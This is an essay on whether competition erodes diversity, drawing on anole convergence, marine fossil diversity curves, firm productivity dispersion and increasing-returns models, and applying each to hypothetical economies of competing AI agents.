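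Some species have no counterpart on another island. Cuba has a semi-aquatic anole that lives beside streams, another that lives on rock walls, and a group of large, slow canopy anoles that may prefer to eat snails. Hispaniola has one that lives in leaf litter. Losos and colleagues list 21 such species. The list may shrink, because Anole Annals (2021) reports evidence for a previously unrecognised ground-dwelling ecomorph on both the islands and the mainland.

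It is also unclear how special the islands are. *The existence and evolution of morphotypes in Anolis lizards* found that convergence was not unusually common within either the island anoles or the mainland ones. This is compatible with the work of Mahler and colleagues, who asked whether the lizard communities of the four islands resembled one another more than chance would predict. The clearer difference was that the specialist types made up a larger share of island communities, possibly because the islands had fewer predators and competitors.

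### Repeated niches and lost types

The islands converged without becoming uniform. The same niches recur from island to island, filled by different species. Puerto Rico's ten species fill five of the six niches, and weighting each niche by its number of species gives an effective number of about 4.5 types. Similarly, if agents in four separate markets came to resemble one another, that alone would not show that any type had taken over.

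Convergence reduces variety across the islands. Suppose four isolated markets each support five equally common roles, and no two markets share a role. If the markets then converge on the same five roles, the total falls from 20 to five. Each market is as varied as before, and all 20 lineages survive, but functional diversity across the markets falls by three quarters.

The sea also protects the lizards' lineage diversity. If someone connected the four markets, each role would have four lineages competing for the same work. They would be close to Hardin's complete competitors, and competitive exclusion could reduce the 20 lineages to five. Many introduced anoles have failed, which suggests that established types might survive for a while. But introduced lizards usually arrive in small numbers, whereas a company could launch a hundred thousand copies of an agent in a new market in one day.

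More than one species may share a niche in the same place. At Soroa in western Cuba, four trunk-ground anoles live together. One prefers the hot, open forest edge, another prefers fairly open areas inside the forest, and two live in deep forest, only one of which stays close to boulders. Species that live higher in the trees more often divide resources by body size, which affects the size of their prey. But many species of the same ecomorph live in different places, such as separate mountain ranges, so Cuba's 14 trunk-ground species need not have 14 different ways of living near the ground.

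### Gould and Conway Morris

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in his book *Wonderful Life* (1989) that evolution depends heavily on accidents. He thought that if we could replay the tape of life, the outcome would be very different. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, argues that there are few good solutions to the problems that environments pose, and that lineages find them again and again. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018), a review of the evidence, quotes his view that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited."

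Sabre teeth evolved at least five times in separate groups of mammals, which supports Conway Morris's view. Plants provide better evidence because their convergence follows the environment. Two forms of photosynthesis that lose less water have each evolved many times, almost always in lineages that now live in dry regions. The anoles are even stronger evidence in one respect, because whole sets of species converged rather than just one trait.

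Blount and colleagues cite New Zealand, whose only native land mammals are bats, as evidence for Gould's side. It evolved kiwis, moas, flightless parrots and giant snails rather than lizards or birds that closely resembled the missing mammals. Elephants, chameleons and the platypus also have ways of life that evolved only once.

The most direct evidence for Gould comes from the one population in Lenski's experiment that evolved the ability to eat citrate. Blount and colleagues restarted this population thousands of times, using bacteria frozen at 16 points in its history, and let it evolve again. The ability reappeared only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations must have made it possible, but their later usefulness for eating citrate can't have been why they spread.

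Lists of examples cannot show how often convergence happens. We know of several lineages that evolved sabre teeth, but not how many others faced the same conditions and did not evolve them. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers know how many populations they started. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 experimental studies covering 17 species and found that populations tended to reach similar fitness, often through changes to the same genes, but rarely through the same mutations.

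In one of these experiments, researchers took a bacterium from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and let its descendants evolve on maltose, another sugar. At first the lineages varied greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but after 1,000 generations their fitness had largely converged. Other experiments suggest that populations converge less when they have been apart for longer or have lived in more different environments. In nature, too, close relatives converge more often than distant ones.

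Part of the dispute is about what counts as the same outcome. In a comment on Losos's article, the biologist Kevin de Queiroz suggested that Gould would have denied that the same *species* would evolve again, but might not have denied that the same ecomorphs would. Luke Mahler replied that Gould had applied his argument broadly and would probably have predicted less matching among the anoles than there is. On either reading of Gould, in both the anoles and the soil bacteria, the roles were easier to predict than the species that filled them.

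### What decides the number of good solutions

The variety of tasks is one influence on diversity. Of the 21 species without a counterpart, 20 live on Cuba and Hispaniola, the two largest islands, which have a wider range of habitats. Williams contrasts the diversity of the four islands with the very limited variety on the smaller islands of the Lesser Antilles. Mahler and colleagues conclude that area affects how easily lineages discover new peaks. But a large island also gives populations more room to become isolated and evolve separately. For agents, the equivalents would be the variety of work that customers pay for and the number of separate places where developers try new designs. If customers in every market paid for the same few services, even agents with very different designs might settle into the same few roles.

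Physics can also limit the number of good solutions, since there are only so many ways to fly or catch prey. These limits often constrain what an organism achieves more tightly than how it is built. The woodpecker and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both find and extract grubs from dead wood, but the woodpecker uses its beak and long tongue while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long, thin finger. Hagman and Ord (2016) give a closer comparison, in which stickleback populations with different mouths produce similar suction when they feed.

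Agents could likewise do the same job equally well with different internal designs. If customers paid only for results, selection would favour one design over another only if it cost less to run. The hidden differences could matter later. Blount and colleagues note that populations with similar fitness in the environment where they evolved often perform differently in a new one. Two agents that check invoices equally well this year might respond very differently to a new kind of fraud.

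Shared ancestry affects which solutions lineages find. Birds have no teeth or fingers to use as the aye-aye does, and primates have no beaks. The anoles all inherited similar bodies and genes, which may be one reason they diversified in the same directions. McGlothlin, Kobiela and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive radiation along a deeply conserved genetic line of least resistance*, argue that the lizards evolved largely in a direction where they already had plenty of inherited variation. But such tendencies are not completely fixed. Feiner, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution of the locomotor skeleton in Anolis lizards*, found that limbs and the bones that support them evolve together in a fundamentally different way on the islands than in the original mainland group.

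AI agents built from the same base model, or trained on similar data, may be like close relatives. If a hundred of them adopted the same way of bargaining, it might be the best way available or just the one their common origin made easiest to find. Comparing them with agents of unrelated design would help show which. If the common origin was responsible, the whole population might be missing profitable niches that a different design could fill, much as eleven of Lenski's twelve populations never used the citrate in their flasks.

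## The fossil record of marine animals

Unlike the anoles' family tree, fossils can show some of the lineages that competition removed long ago. Shelled sea animals have left a record of more than 500 million years, during which they competed for food and space with no authority to protect the weaker kinds. If competition makes life uniform in the long run, later seas should contain fewer kinds of animal than earlier ones, or a few kinds should make up a much larger share of all the animals.

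A level or rising count would show that competition has not removed kinds of animals faster than evolution has produced them, but it would not prove that competition preserves diversity.

### How palaeontologists count

Palaeontologists usually count *genera*, groups of closely related species such as the one that contains lions, tigers and leopards. Benson, Butler and colleagues explain in *Biodiversity in space and time* that fossil genera are easier to recognise than fossil species and need less complete sampling, but that the number of genera may not exactly follow the number of species.

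Raw counts of genera mislead because larger collections contain more of them. Suppose two ancient seas each had 100 equally common genera. A collection of 100 fossils from one sea would contain about 63 genera, while a collection of 1,000 from the other would contain practically all 100. In 1976 the palaeontologist David Raup pointed out that the number of known fossil species closely follows the volume and area of sedimentary rock. According to his abstract, which TalkOrigins reprints, this holds even in regions such as Canada, where younger rocks are no more extensive than older ones. He saw no compelling evidence that the number of invertebrate species had generally increased.

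Another bias in older compilations made recent intervals look richer than they were. These compilations listed only the first and last appearance of each genus and assumed that it was present in between. A genus that is alive today therefore counts as present in every interval since its first fossil, even if nobody has found a second one, while an extinct genus counts only up to its last known fossil.

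Alroy, Aberhan and colleagues (2008), in *Phanerozoic Trends in the Global Diversity of Marine Invertebrates*, dealt with both problems. They used a database of 284,816 fossil finds, which records where and when each genus was found. They divided the record into 48 intervals of about 11 million years, drew collections at random from each until they had an estimated 16,200 specimens, and counted the genera. They repeated the draw and averaged the results. They left out most samples from soft sediment, because small shells are easier to extract from it and it is rare among older deposits.

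Even with equal samples, estimates of global diversity depend on where the fossils come from. Benson and colleagues report that the geographic spread of the fossils alone explains 35–85% of the variation in supposedly global curves. The diversity of crocodiles and their relatives, for instance, declined on every continent over the past 35 million years, yet one global analysis showed it rising strongly. The apparent rise came from continents such as Africa and South America, which have few or no fossils from the earlier part of the record.

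More digging will not soon fill the gaps in the fossil record. Neubauer and Harzhauser (2026), in *Staking out the frontiers*, divided the ancient shallow seas into a grid and found fossil collections in only 10.7% of the cells on average. For more than a quarter of the time intervals, they expect no new areas to be added if present collecting trends continue. The record also consists mostly of animals with hard parts. Benson and colleagues cite the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit that preserves soft bodies. Only 14% of its genera would be known without that exceptional preservation.

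### How much diversity rose

The palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski compiled the most influential of the older curves. In it, the number of genera rises early, stays roughly level for about 200 million years, collapses in the mass extinction at the end of the Permian period 252 million years ago, and then climbs far above its old level.

Alroy and colleagues showed that most of this climb depends on the counting method. When they applied Sepkoski's method to their own data, they got almost the same curve. When they corrected for sampling, the rise shrank to less than a factor of two, and most of it happened more than 100 million years ago. The latest interval had only 1.14 times as many genera as the richest interval before the end-Permian extinction.

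In *The spatial structure of Phanerozoic marine animal diversity* (2020), published in *Science*, Roger Close and colleagues compared regions of similar size instead of using global totals. They found that diversity varied about as much from region to region as it did through time, largely because of reefs. The University of Birmingham's summary, *Ocean biodiversity has not increased substantially for hundreds of millions of years* (2020), describes one upward step rather than a sustained rise. The step came soon after the extinction that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, and snails and slugs contributed much of it.

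Close, Benson and colleagues (2025), in *Reefal regions were biodiversity hotspots throughout the Phanerozoic*, divided the sea floor into cells about 1,000 kilometres apart. Diversity in cells with reefs had probably reached modern levels by the Ordovician period, more than 440 million years ago, and has shown no lasting trend since. In cells without reefs, diversity roughly doubled after the dinosaurs died out, but the increase was modest when the researchers used only fossils from hardened rock.

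| Count | Earlier period used for comparison | Size of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Sepkoski's data, uncorrected | About 485–359 million years ago | 3.5 times |
| Alroy and colleagues, uncorrected | About 485–359 million years ago | 3.7 times |
| Alroy and colleagues, corrected | Typical interval before the end-Permian extinction | 1.7 times |
| Close and colleagues, regions with reefs | Ordovician onwards | No lasting increase |
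| Close and colleagues, regions without reefs | Most of the time before 66 million years ago | About 2 times, or less in hard rock |

None of these counts shows the long-run fall that would meet the test. Counts alone could not rule out a takeover in which a few genera came to supply nearly all the animals, but other evidence is against this. Alroy and colleagues measured evenness as the chance that two specimens picked at random belong to different genera. If this chance rises from 0.60 to 0.75, the inverse Simpson measure rises from 2.5 to 4. Their estimates were highest in roughly the last 100 million years. They imply that 200 specimens would contain about 11 genera near the end of the Ordovician and about 19 in the recent geological past.

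Diversity curves for marine fossils are better evidence about lineage diversity than about functional diversity, because the number of genera could stay the same while the genera converged on similar ways of life.

### Whether diversity has a ceiling

If the number of kinds has stayed fairly level, something may be regulating it. Rabosky and Hurlbert argue in *Species Richness at Continental Scales Is Dominated by Ecological Limits* (2015) that crowding limits the number of species even across continents. As species accumulate, each has fewer resources, so existing species die out more often or new ones form less often.

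Suppose that in a region with S species, each species produces new ones at a rate of 0.2 − 0.001S per million years, and dies out at a rate of 0.1. The total stops changing when

0.2 − 0.001S = 0.1, so S = 100.

When the total is steady near 100 species, about ten still appear and ten disappear every million years. If a catastrophe leaves only 20 species, the total at first grows by 8% per million years and then levels off again near 100. Halving the extinction rate would raise this ceiling to 150, so the ceiling is not a fixed number of niches.

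Alroy and colleagues also favour some kind of limit on diversity. A net gain of 1% per million years would have multiplied the number of genera almost ninetyfold in 450 million years, but they found less than a doubling. Diversity also rebounded quickly after mass extinctions, which is expected if empty space speeds up the formation of new species. The end-Permian extinction removed 78% of genera, but diversity in the following interval was only 32% lower than before.

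Luke Harmon and Susan Harrison took the opposite side in *The American Naturalist* in 2015. *Productivity, niche availability, species richness, and extinction risk* summarises their argument that ecosystems can usually hold more species than they naturally contain. Some of the evidence comes from biological invasions, in which introduced species often establish themselves without an equal number of native species disappearing. On this view, barriers to movement and changes in habitat affect diversity across a continent more than any ceiling does. Critics also dispute the fossil evidence, and a level curve could result from repeated mass extinctions that cut diversity back before it reached a limit.

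Evidence from single groups partly supports the limits hypothesis. Benson and colleagues cite strong statistical evidence that crowding slowed the diversification of planktonic foraminifera, which are drifting, single-celled marine organisms with shells, and weaker evidence for North American land mammals. Eos reports that the total mass of marine life has changed along with the number of kinds over 541 million years. This fits the idea that more food supports more species, although the correlation does not show which caused the other.

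If diversity has a ceiling, that ceiling has moved over time. Flowering plants greatly increased the number of plant species living together, and land vertebrates became more diverse after mammals replaced dinosaurs. A new ability can open up unused resources, as the ability to eat citrate did in Lenski's flask. Limits that last for tens of millions of years but shift after innovations or disasters seem to fit the record better than a permanent ceiling or unchecked growth.

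Neither side of the dispute expects a few efficient species to take over, but both assume that new species keep forming. If new species stopped forming in the example above while extinction continued at the same rate, the number of species would halve about every seven million years. A population of AI agents that received no new designs would likewise only lose types, unless something protected the existing ones.

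### Clams and brachiopods

Total diversity can stay stable while one large group replaces another. Brachiopods, like most clams, have two-part shells and filter food from the water, but the two groups are not closely related. Brachiopods dominated many sea floors before the end-Permian extinction, whereas clams are far more diverse today. Palaeontologists long treated this change as a standard case of a superior competitor gradually displacing an inferior one.

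Stephen Jay Gould and Bradford Calloway tested this account in 1980 by counting the genera of clams and brachiopods through time. The two counts tended to rise and fall together, both before the extinction and after it, whereas steady displacement would have made brachiopods decline as clams increased. The main change came during the extinction, which devastated the brachiopods but harmed the clams much less.

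Later researchers have not fully agreed on whether clams outcompeted brachiopods. In 2014 Jonathan Payne and colleagues estimated that clams' energy use had grown more than a hundredfold, while that of brachiopods had fallen by more than half. All the food that brachiopods lost would have met only a small part of the clams' needs, so clams must have got most of their food from new sources. But in 2015 Lee Hsiang Liow and colleagues found that brachiopods produced new genera faster when clams were dying out faster, which suggests that clams had been slowing their diversification. Zhen Guo and colleagues, using a different statistical model in 2023, found no sign of such competition and attributed the switch from brachiopods to clams to the end-Permian extinction and the groups' different responses to hot seas afterwards.

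The 2025 regional analysis found that a set of groups including clams, snails and sea urchins was already important in reef regions more than 100 million years before the end-Permian extinction. The older set, which includes brachiopods, kept roughly the same diversity until the extinction and declined gradually afterwards. This is evidence against a rapid takeover, but the newer groups could still have slowly displaced the older ones after the extinction weakened them.

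Established AI agents might also hold their position against better rivals until a shock, such as a security flaw, removes most of the established agents. The types that happened to survive could then fill the market. Their success would depend partly on what they could withstand, not just on how efficiently they had competed before the shock.

### What happens when separate faunas meet

Separate regions can hold more species between them than one connected region, because a species that wins in one place cannot reach the others. Benson and colleagues note that global diversity can therefore change even if the number of species within each region stays the same. Late in the era before the end-Permian extinction, when the continents were joining into the supercontinent Pangaea, the corrected global count was low although local evenness remained relatively high. Alroy and colleagues suggest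 that the loss of separate regions may explain the difference, but they say the idea needs more work.

By about three million years ago, a land bridge at Panama had divided the tropical Atlantic from the Pacific, and many marine populations evolved separately on either side. The same bridge connected North and South America, whose mammals had evolved mostly apart for tens of millions of years. Biologists call the resulting exchange of species the Great American Interchange.

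Larry Marshall and colleagues reported in 1982 that the number of mammal families in South America rose from 32 before the exchange to 39, then fell to 35. North America had a similar rise and fall. Each continent ended up with about as many families as before, but the two shared more of them. The exchange did not affect both sides equally. In 2020 Juan Carrillo and colleagues found that South America's native mammals had died out at a higher rate, which explained why mammals of northern origin became so prominent there. Competition may have contributed, as may predators and changes in climate.

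Introduced species are repeating this experiment much faster. Dov Sax and Steven Gaines argued in 2003 that the number of species can fall worldwide while it rises in many individual places. New Zealand has about 2,000 native plant species. Roughly as many introduced species now grow wild there, and only a handful of natives have died out, so the country's number of plant species has almost doubled. But the introduced species already existed elsewhere, so they add nothing to the world total.

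Suppose two islands each have 100 species and share none. After people connect them, 20 of each island's native species go extinct, and 60 of the remaining 80 spread to the other island. Each island now has 140 species, but the two together have 160 instead of 200, and 120 of these live on both islands.

Agents could follow the same pattern. If a platform connected several closed markets, customers in each might see more types of agent than before while the total number of types fell. Someone who surveyed only one market would then think diversity was growing. The local gain might also be temporary. Many introduced plants arrived within the past two centuries, and competitive exclusion can take much longer.

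### How far the comparison reaches

Marine animals spread slowly compared with software. Clam larvae may drift for weeks, and they cannot cross a continent. Some of the sea's diversity therefore depends on barriers that AI agents would not face unless someone built them.

Animals also copy themselves imperfectly. When a successful species spreads over a wide area, its populations can become isolated, change in different ways and eventually stop interbreeding. Its success can therefore create new species that may later compete with it. A successful AI agent, by contrast, could make a million exact copies of itself without creating a new type.

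Barriers to interbreeding keep species distinct. A clam cannot pass a useful gene to a brachiopod through ordinary reproduction, so each lineage has to evolve its own adaptations. If AI agents copied one another's tools, weaker lineages might escape extinction, but the surviving lineages would become more alike in what they do.

The fossil record would also not show short takeovers. Because the diversity curve uses intervals of 11 million years, a species could dominate the seas for 100,000 years and then give way to many others without causing a dip in the curve. The evidence counts against permanent uniformity, but people living among competing AI agents would also care about uniformity that lasted a century.

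A further difficulty, Bostrom points out, is that we could only observe a past that led to intelligent observers. He imagines that life dies out before producing them on 99.9% of the planets where it begins. The inhabitants of the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken history of success, so seeing such a history is no evidence that success was likely.

The same reasoning might apply to diversity. On one hypothesis, life stays varied on 90% of planets, and on another it stays varied on 0.1%. If we picked a planet at random and found varied life, this would favour the first hypothesis by 900 to 1. But if intelligent observers evolve only where life stays varied, every observer will find a varied past under either hypothesis, so finding one favours neither. Some philosophers would reject this conclusion because they count our existence as evidence for hypotheses on which observers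 are common.

Even if Bostrom is right, the effect applies only to past events that observers needed in order to exist. Human evolution required animals with complex brains and an ecosystem that could feed them, but it probably did not require snails to diversify after the dinosaurs died out, or brachiopods to survive alongside clams. The marine record is therefore better evidence about how competing groups fare once complex life exists than about how often simple replicators give rise to complex life.

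## Firms in competitive markets

Fossils show which groups of animals lasted but not how efficiently each used its food. Economists can measure a similar kind of efficiency in firms, because governments collect data on what factories use and sell. Firms also compete for paying customers, like the agents in the hypothetical economy, but they cannot make exact copies of themselves.

### Why economists expected inefficient firms to disappear

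Economic theory usually assumes that firms maximise profit. Critics objected that managers do not and cannot make the necessary calculations. Friedman (1953) replied that economists should judge the assumption by what firms do, not by what managers say. He also appealed to natural selection, arguing that firms that happen to act much like profit-maximisers will prosper and grow, while others will lose money and close, whatever their managers believe.

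In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) had already argued from selection but drew a weaker conclusion. A firm that makes a profit survives, even if it could have made a much larger one. The fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. Selection also acts only on practices that some firm has tried, so every survivor may be far from the best possible design.

Selection can still change an industry without anyone intending it. Suppose wages rise and no manager changes the firm's workforce or machinery. Firms that already used few workers and much machinery now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The average firm in the industry then has fewer workers per machine.

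Alchian also warned that survival doesn't prove skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may likewise have been lucky, and we can't tell without knowing how many firms started.

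Alchian doubted that firms would converge on the best action, because conditions often change before trial and error can find it. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), mainstream economists nevertheless came to value his article as a defence of profit maximisation.

### How much inefficiency survives

Economists measure a plant's efficiency by its *total factor productivity*, which is its output divided by a weighted combination of its labour, machinery and materials. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reviewed the evidence for narrowly defined industries. In US manufacturing, the plant at the 90th percentile of its industry makes on average 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Some industries have much larger gaps. Fox and Smeets found an average ratio of 3.27 in eight Danish manufacturing and service industries.

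Competition removes some inefficient producers. More productive firms are more likely to survive, which Syverson calls a robust finding in almost every country, period and industry. But this selection is slow or weak enough to leave a large productivity gap between firms at any given time.

The most productive plants do not necessarily stay the most productive. About 60–80% of a plant's productivity lead carries over to the next year, and at 70%, only 17% of the lead remains after five years. Errors in a single year's figures may exaggerate this fading, and Klenow (2022) reports that much of the dispersion in one common measure of productivity is persistent. In either case, the gap between more and less productive plants outlasts many individual plants' leads.

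Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, used the same method to compare three countries. They distinguished *revenue productivity*, how much money a plant earns from its inputs, from *physical productivity*, how much it produces from them. They had no direct data on quantities, so they inferred physical productivity from revenue and an assumption about how demand responds to price.

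| Country and year | Revenue productivity, 90th to 10th percentile | Physical productivity, 75th to 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| India, 1994 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| China, 2005 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| United States, 1997 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

The American figure to compare with India's 5.0 is therefore 3.3. Comparing Syverson's 1.92 with the Indian and Chinese ratios would exaggerate the difference between the countries. The Chinese survey left out most small private firms, which may have made China's gaps look smaller than they were.

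In Hsieh and Klenow's model, an efficient plant expands until its price falls enough that its inputs earn no more than they would elsewhere. Revenue productivity should then be equal across an industry, even if physical productivity varies widely. Large gaps in revenue productivity suggest that something stops efficient plants from expanding or keeps inefficient ones open. In China, state-owned plants had 41% lower revenue productivity than private domestic ones, as if subsidies kept them going. Hsieh and Klenow estimated that allocating labour and capital as efficiently as the United States does would raise manufacturing productivity by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India. They acknowledged that measurement error and other omissions could inflate such estimates.

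Some inefficient plants in China and India may survive because governments protect them, so their survival is not necessarily evidence that competition preserves variety. A world of agents with no central authority would have no such protection. The American gap is better evidence for that world, though even the United States has subsidies and regulations.

### Why the best firm does not take the whole market

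Under the R* rule, only the type that breaks even at the lowest price survives, but Syverson sketches a model in which producers of very different efficiency survive together. In the model, entrants pay to find out how productive they are, and those that could not cover their costs leave at once.

A numerical version shows the difference. Suppose a plant with efficiency A spends q²/(2A) to make q units, plus a fixed cost of 10. Each further unit costs q/A, so if the price is 2, the plant expands until q = 2A. Its profit is

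4A − 2A − 10 = 2A − 10.

A plant with efficiency A = 5 makes 10 units and breaks even. A plant with A = 10 makes 20 units and earns a profit of 10, but it does not take the whole market, because a 21st unit would cost more to make than the price of 2. If new entrants push the price down to 1.8, the minimum efficiency for survival rises from 5 to about 6.2. Competition therefore removes the least efficient plants, but others survive alongside the most efficient.

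The less efficient plants survive because the efficient plant's costs rise as it grows. In ecological terms, it limits itself before crowding out its rivals. AI agents might not limit themselves this way. If the thousandth copy of a program runs as cheaply as the first, the most efficient type can keep expanding until it runs short of customers or computing power, and a shortage of computing power would raise its rivals' costs too.

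Differences between products also limit how far the best firm can grow. A bakery that makes rye bread loses few customers to a more efficient maker of white bread. Distance has a similar effect. Ready-mixed concrete has to reach the building site before it hardens, so an inefficient plant may survive if the nearest efficient one is two hours away. In a 2004 study of this industry, Syverson found that areas with more construction per square mile had more productive plants on average and smaller productivity gaps between plants. Customers there could switch suppliers easily, which made it harder for inefficient plants to survive. A market in which any customer can reach any agent would resemble these dense areas.

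Firms can keep using old equipment because replacing it is expensive. Suppose an old machine makes saw blades for $5 each in running costs, while a new one would cost $3 per blade to run and another $3 per blade to buy. The owner should keep the old machine until it wears out, even though a firm that already owned the new one would be more efficient. *Competitive Diffusion* (1993) suggests that firms may also keep using old methods, and so differ in their technologies, because it is costly to find out what their rivals know.

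Slow imitation seems to matter for management too. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen had interviewers score more than 700 firms in four countries on 18 practices, such as how they set targets and promoted staff. Syverson reports that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these scores was associated with 3.2–7.5% higher productivity. Much of what counted as good practice was standard advice from management consultants, so many firms had not adopted methods they could have learned from others. Firms scored lower where competition was weak, and also where the founder's eldest son had inherited the top job.

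Management accounts for only part of the gap, since the same move along the productivity scale is a 32% difference. The rest may include unmeasured differences, such as the quality of workers or machines. Syverson calls total factor productivity partly a measure of our ignorance, because it covers all output not explained by recorded inputs.

Old equipment and slow imitation would probably protect agents less than they protect factories. An operator can replace a program within minutes, and an agent that obtains a rival's system prompt can use it immediately. Agents would still have some of this protection if they kept their methods secret or if their customers found it troublesome to switch.

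### Selection for profit

Even where competition works well, it rewards profit, which is not the same as efficiency. Suppose a city plant makes a box for $8 and sells it for $9, while a remote plant makes the same box for $10 and sells it for $12. Each sells 1,000 boxes and has $1,500 in other costs. The city plant loses $500 and closes. The remote plant earns $500 and stays open, although it uses more resources per box.

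Studies that measure output by revenue would miss this, because the remote plant also earns more per dollar of inputs. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated efficiency from price by studying industries with records of both quantities and prices. The products, which included concrete, white bread and cardboard boxes, were nearly uniform, so quality explained little of the difference in prices. Physically efficient plants tended to charge less, while plants that earned more per dollar of inputs tended to charge more. Efficiency and demand each helped plants survive, but differences in demand mattered more.

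A few efficient replicators would therefore take over only if efficiency were the main source of profit. Agents could also profit from a well-known name, a contract with a large platform or customers who could not leave. If many such advantages were spread among different agents, inefficient types could survive. But one such advantage could let a single inefficient type displace more efficient ones.

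### Increasing returns

Most of the mechanisms described so far slow a leader down. Under *increasing returns*, a type does better as it becomes more common, as when the growth law for replicators has p above 1. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting railways use it. Technologies can also improve as their users gain experience.

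Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, set out a model of this process, which he published in a journal in 1989. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time. Each buyer chooses once and keeps the choice. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but they arrive in random order. Let nA and nB be the numbers who have already chosen each technology, and suppose a buyer who naturally prefers A gets

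10 + 0.1·nA from A, or 8 + 0.1·nB from B.

This buyer chooses B only if 8 + 0.1·nB is greater than 10 + 0.1·nA, which means

nB − nA > 20.

The other buyers have the opposite preference, so they choose A once its lead exceeds 20.

Until then, each new buyer is equally likely to extend or reduce the lead. One technology will eventually reach a lead of 21 by chance, after an average of 21², or 441, buyers. From then on, everybody chooses the leader, because even buyers who naturally prefer the other technology do better with the leader. Its share of all purchases then approaches 100%.

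If returns are diminishing, so that popularity makes each technology worse, perhaps because its parts become scarce, the two signs before 0.1 become negative. Buyers who naturally prefer A now turn to B when A is more than 20 ahead, which shrinks the lead. After 10,000 buyers, neither technology can have much more than 50.1% of the market. Under increasing returns, the same buyers with the same natural preferences produce a takeover by one technology.

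### Why the winner need not be better

In Arthur's model, an accident of timing can decide which technology takes the market, especially when the rivals are closely matched. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* uses the standard gambler's ruin formula to calculate the odds. If 51% of buyers naturally prefer A and 49% prefer B, B has about a 30% chance of taking the market. If 60% prefer A, B's chance falls to about 1 in 5,000.

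A technology can also lose because its advantages come too late. Suppose all buyers are alike, and each gets a benefit of 10 + 0.1·nA from technology A or 8 + 0.3·nB from technology B, where nA and nB are the numbers of earlier buyers who chose each. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A slightly better for the second, and later buyers choose it for the same reason. After 100 buyers, A gives the next one 20. If the first 100 had chosen B, B would give the next one 38. Every buyer has made the best choice available at the time, but the market has settled on the technology with less potential.

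Arthur's assumptions rule out some ways of escaping this result. Nobody owns the technologies, buyers do not act together, and no third technology arrives. In practice, a company that owned B and saw its potential might sell it at a loss until it had enough users, and a new invention could displace both technologies.

Clear cases of a market settling on an inferior product are also hard to find. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly beat better layouts because typists had already learned it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for a better rival layout was poor. Their criticism casts doubt on how often inferior products win, but not on how markets can become uniform.

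Increasing returns can make each market uniform while leaving differences between markets. Arthur imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough drivers choose one side, everyone else has to follow. On two unconnected islands, drivers might settle on opposite sides. Different kinds of agent could take over separate markets in the same way if they learn from their customers or work best with copies of themselves. If someone then connected the markets, the most common kind would have an advantage everywhere.

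### Superstar firms

In many industries, a few very large firms have gained market share in recent decades. David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues examined US census data for 1982–2012 in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020). The four largest firms' share of sales rose from about 38% to 43% in the average manufacturing industry and from about 15% to 30% in retail.

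Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of all firms' market shares. The inverse Simpson measure of diversity is one divided by that sum. Suppose the four largest firms in a retail industry have equal shares and every other firm has 1%. If the four firms' combined share rises from 15% to 30% of sales, the inverse Simpson measure falls from about 71 to 34. By this measure, the industry has lost about half its diversity but is still far more diverse than one with only three or four types.

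Autor and colleagues think that globalisation and new technology have made competition tougher and so moved sales towards the most productive firms, perhaps because customers can compare prices more easily. Concentration rose more in industries where technology was advancing faster, which fits this explanation. Other economists, including Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, give more weight to barriers that keep new competitors out.

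The trend may be much older than the internet. Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann reported in 2024 that the largest 0.1% of US corporations held 47% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 88% in the 2010s. But the United States has millions of corporations, so the top 0.1% still includes thousands of firms in many industries.

National figures can also differ from what customers experience locally. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found that concentration had risen nationally since 1990 but fallen in local markets. When a large chain opens a branch in a town, it adds a competitor there while increasing its share of the national market. The same thing happens when a plant species spreads from one island to another. However, Dominic Smith and Sergio Ocampo used more detailed census data on what shops sell and found that local retail concentration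 had risen almost in parallel with national concentration.

Measured concentration also depends on how broadly a market is defined. Lanier Benkard, Ali Yurukoglu and Anthony Zhang used a survey of American consumers to show that concentration fell within narrow product markets between 1994 and 2019 but rose in the broader sectors that contained them. This was probably because large firms entered one another's product lines.

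### Why organisations differ and why they grow alike

In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Michael Hannan and John Freeman asked why there are so many kinds of organisations, echoing Hutchinson's question about animals. Their answer relied on selection because they doubted that organisations could change themselves much. Past investments, internal politics and legal barriers hold an organisation to its original form, so new forms mostly spread when new organisations replace old ones.

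"The Population Ecology of Organizations" (1977) applies Levin's bound to organisations, so that the number of kinds cannot exceed the number of limiting factors. Different customers, laws and sources of money can support different kinds of organisation. If a single source, such as the state, comes to control most of what organisations need, fewer kinds can be supported.

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell started from the opposite observation in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). They asked why organisations in the same field, such as hospitals or publishers, become so alike. They accepted that competition could have this effect, but described three other causes:

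- Laws and powerful customers can force organisations to adopt the same practices.
- Organisations that are unsure what works copy others that seem successful.
- Managers with the same professional training bring the same methods wherever they work.

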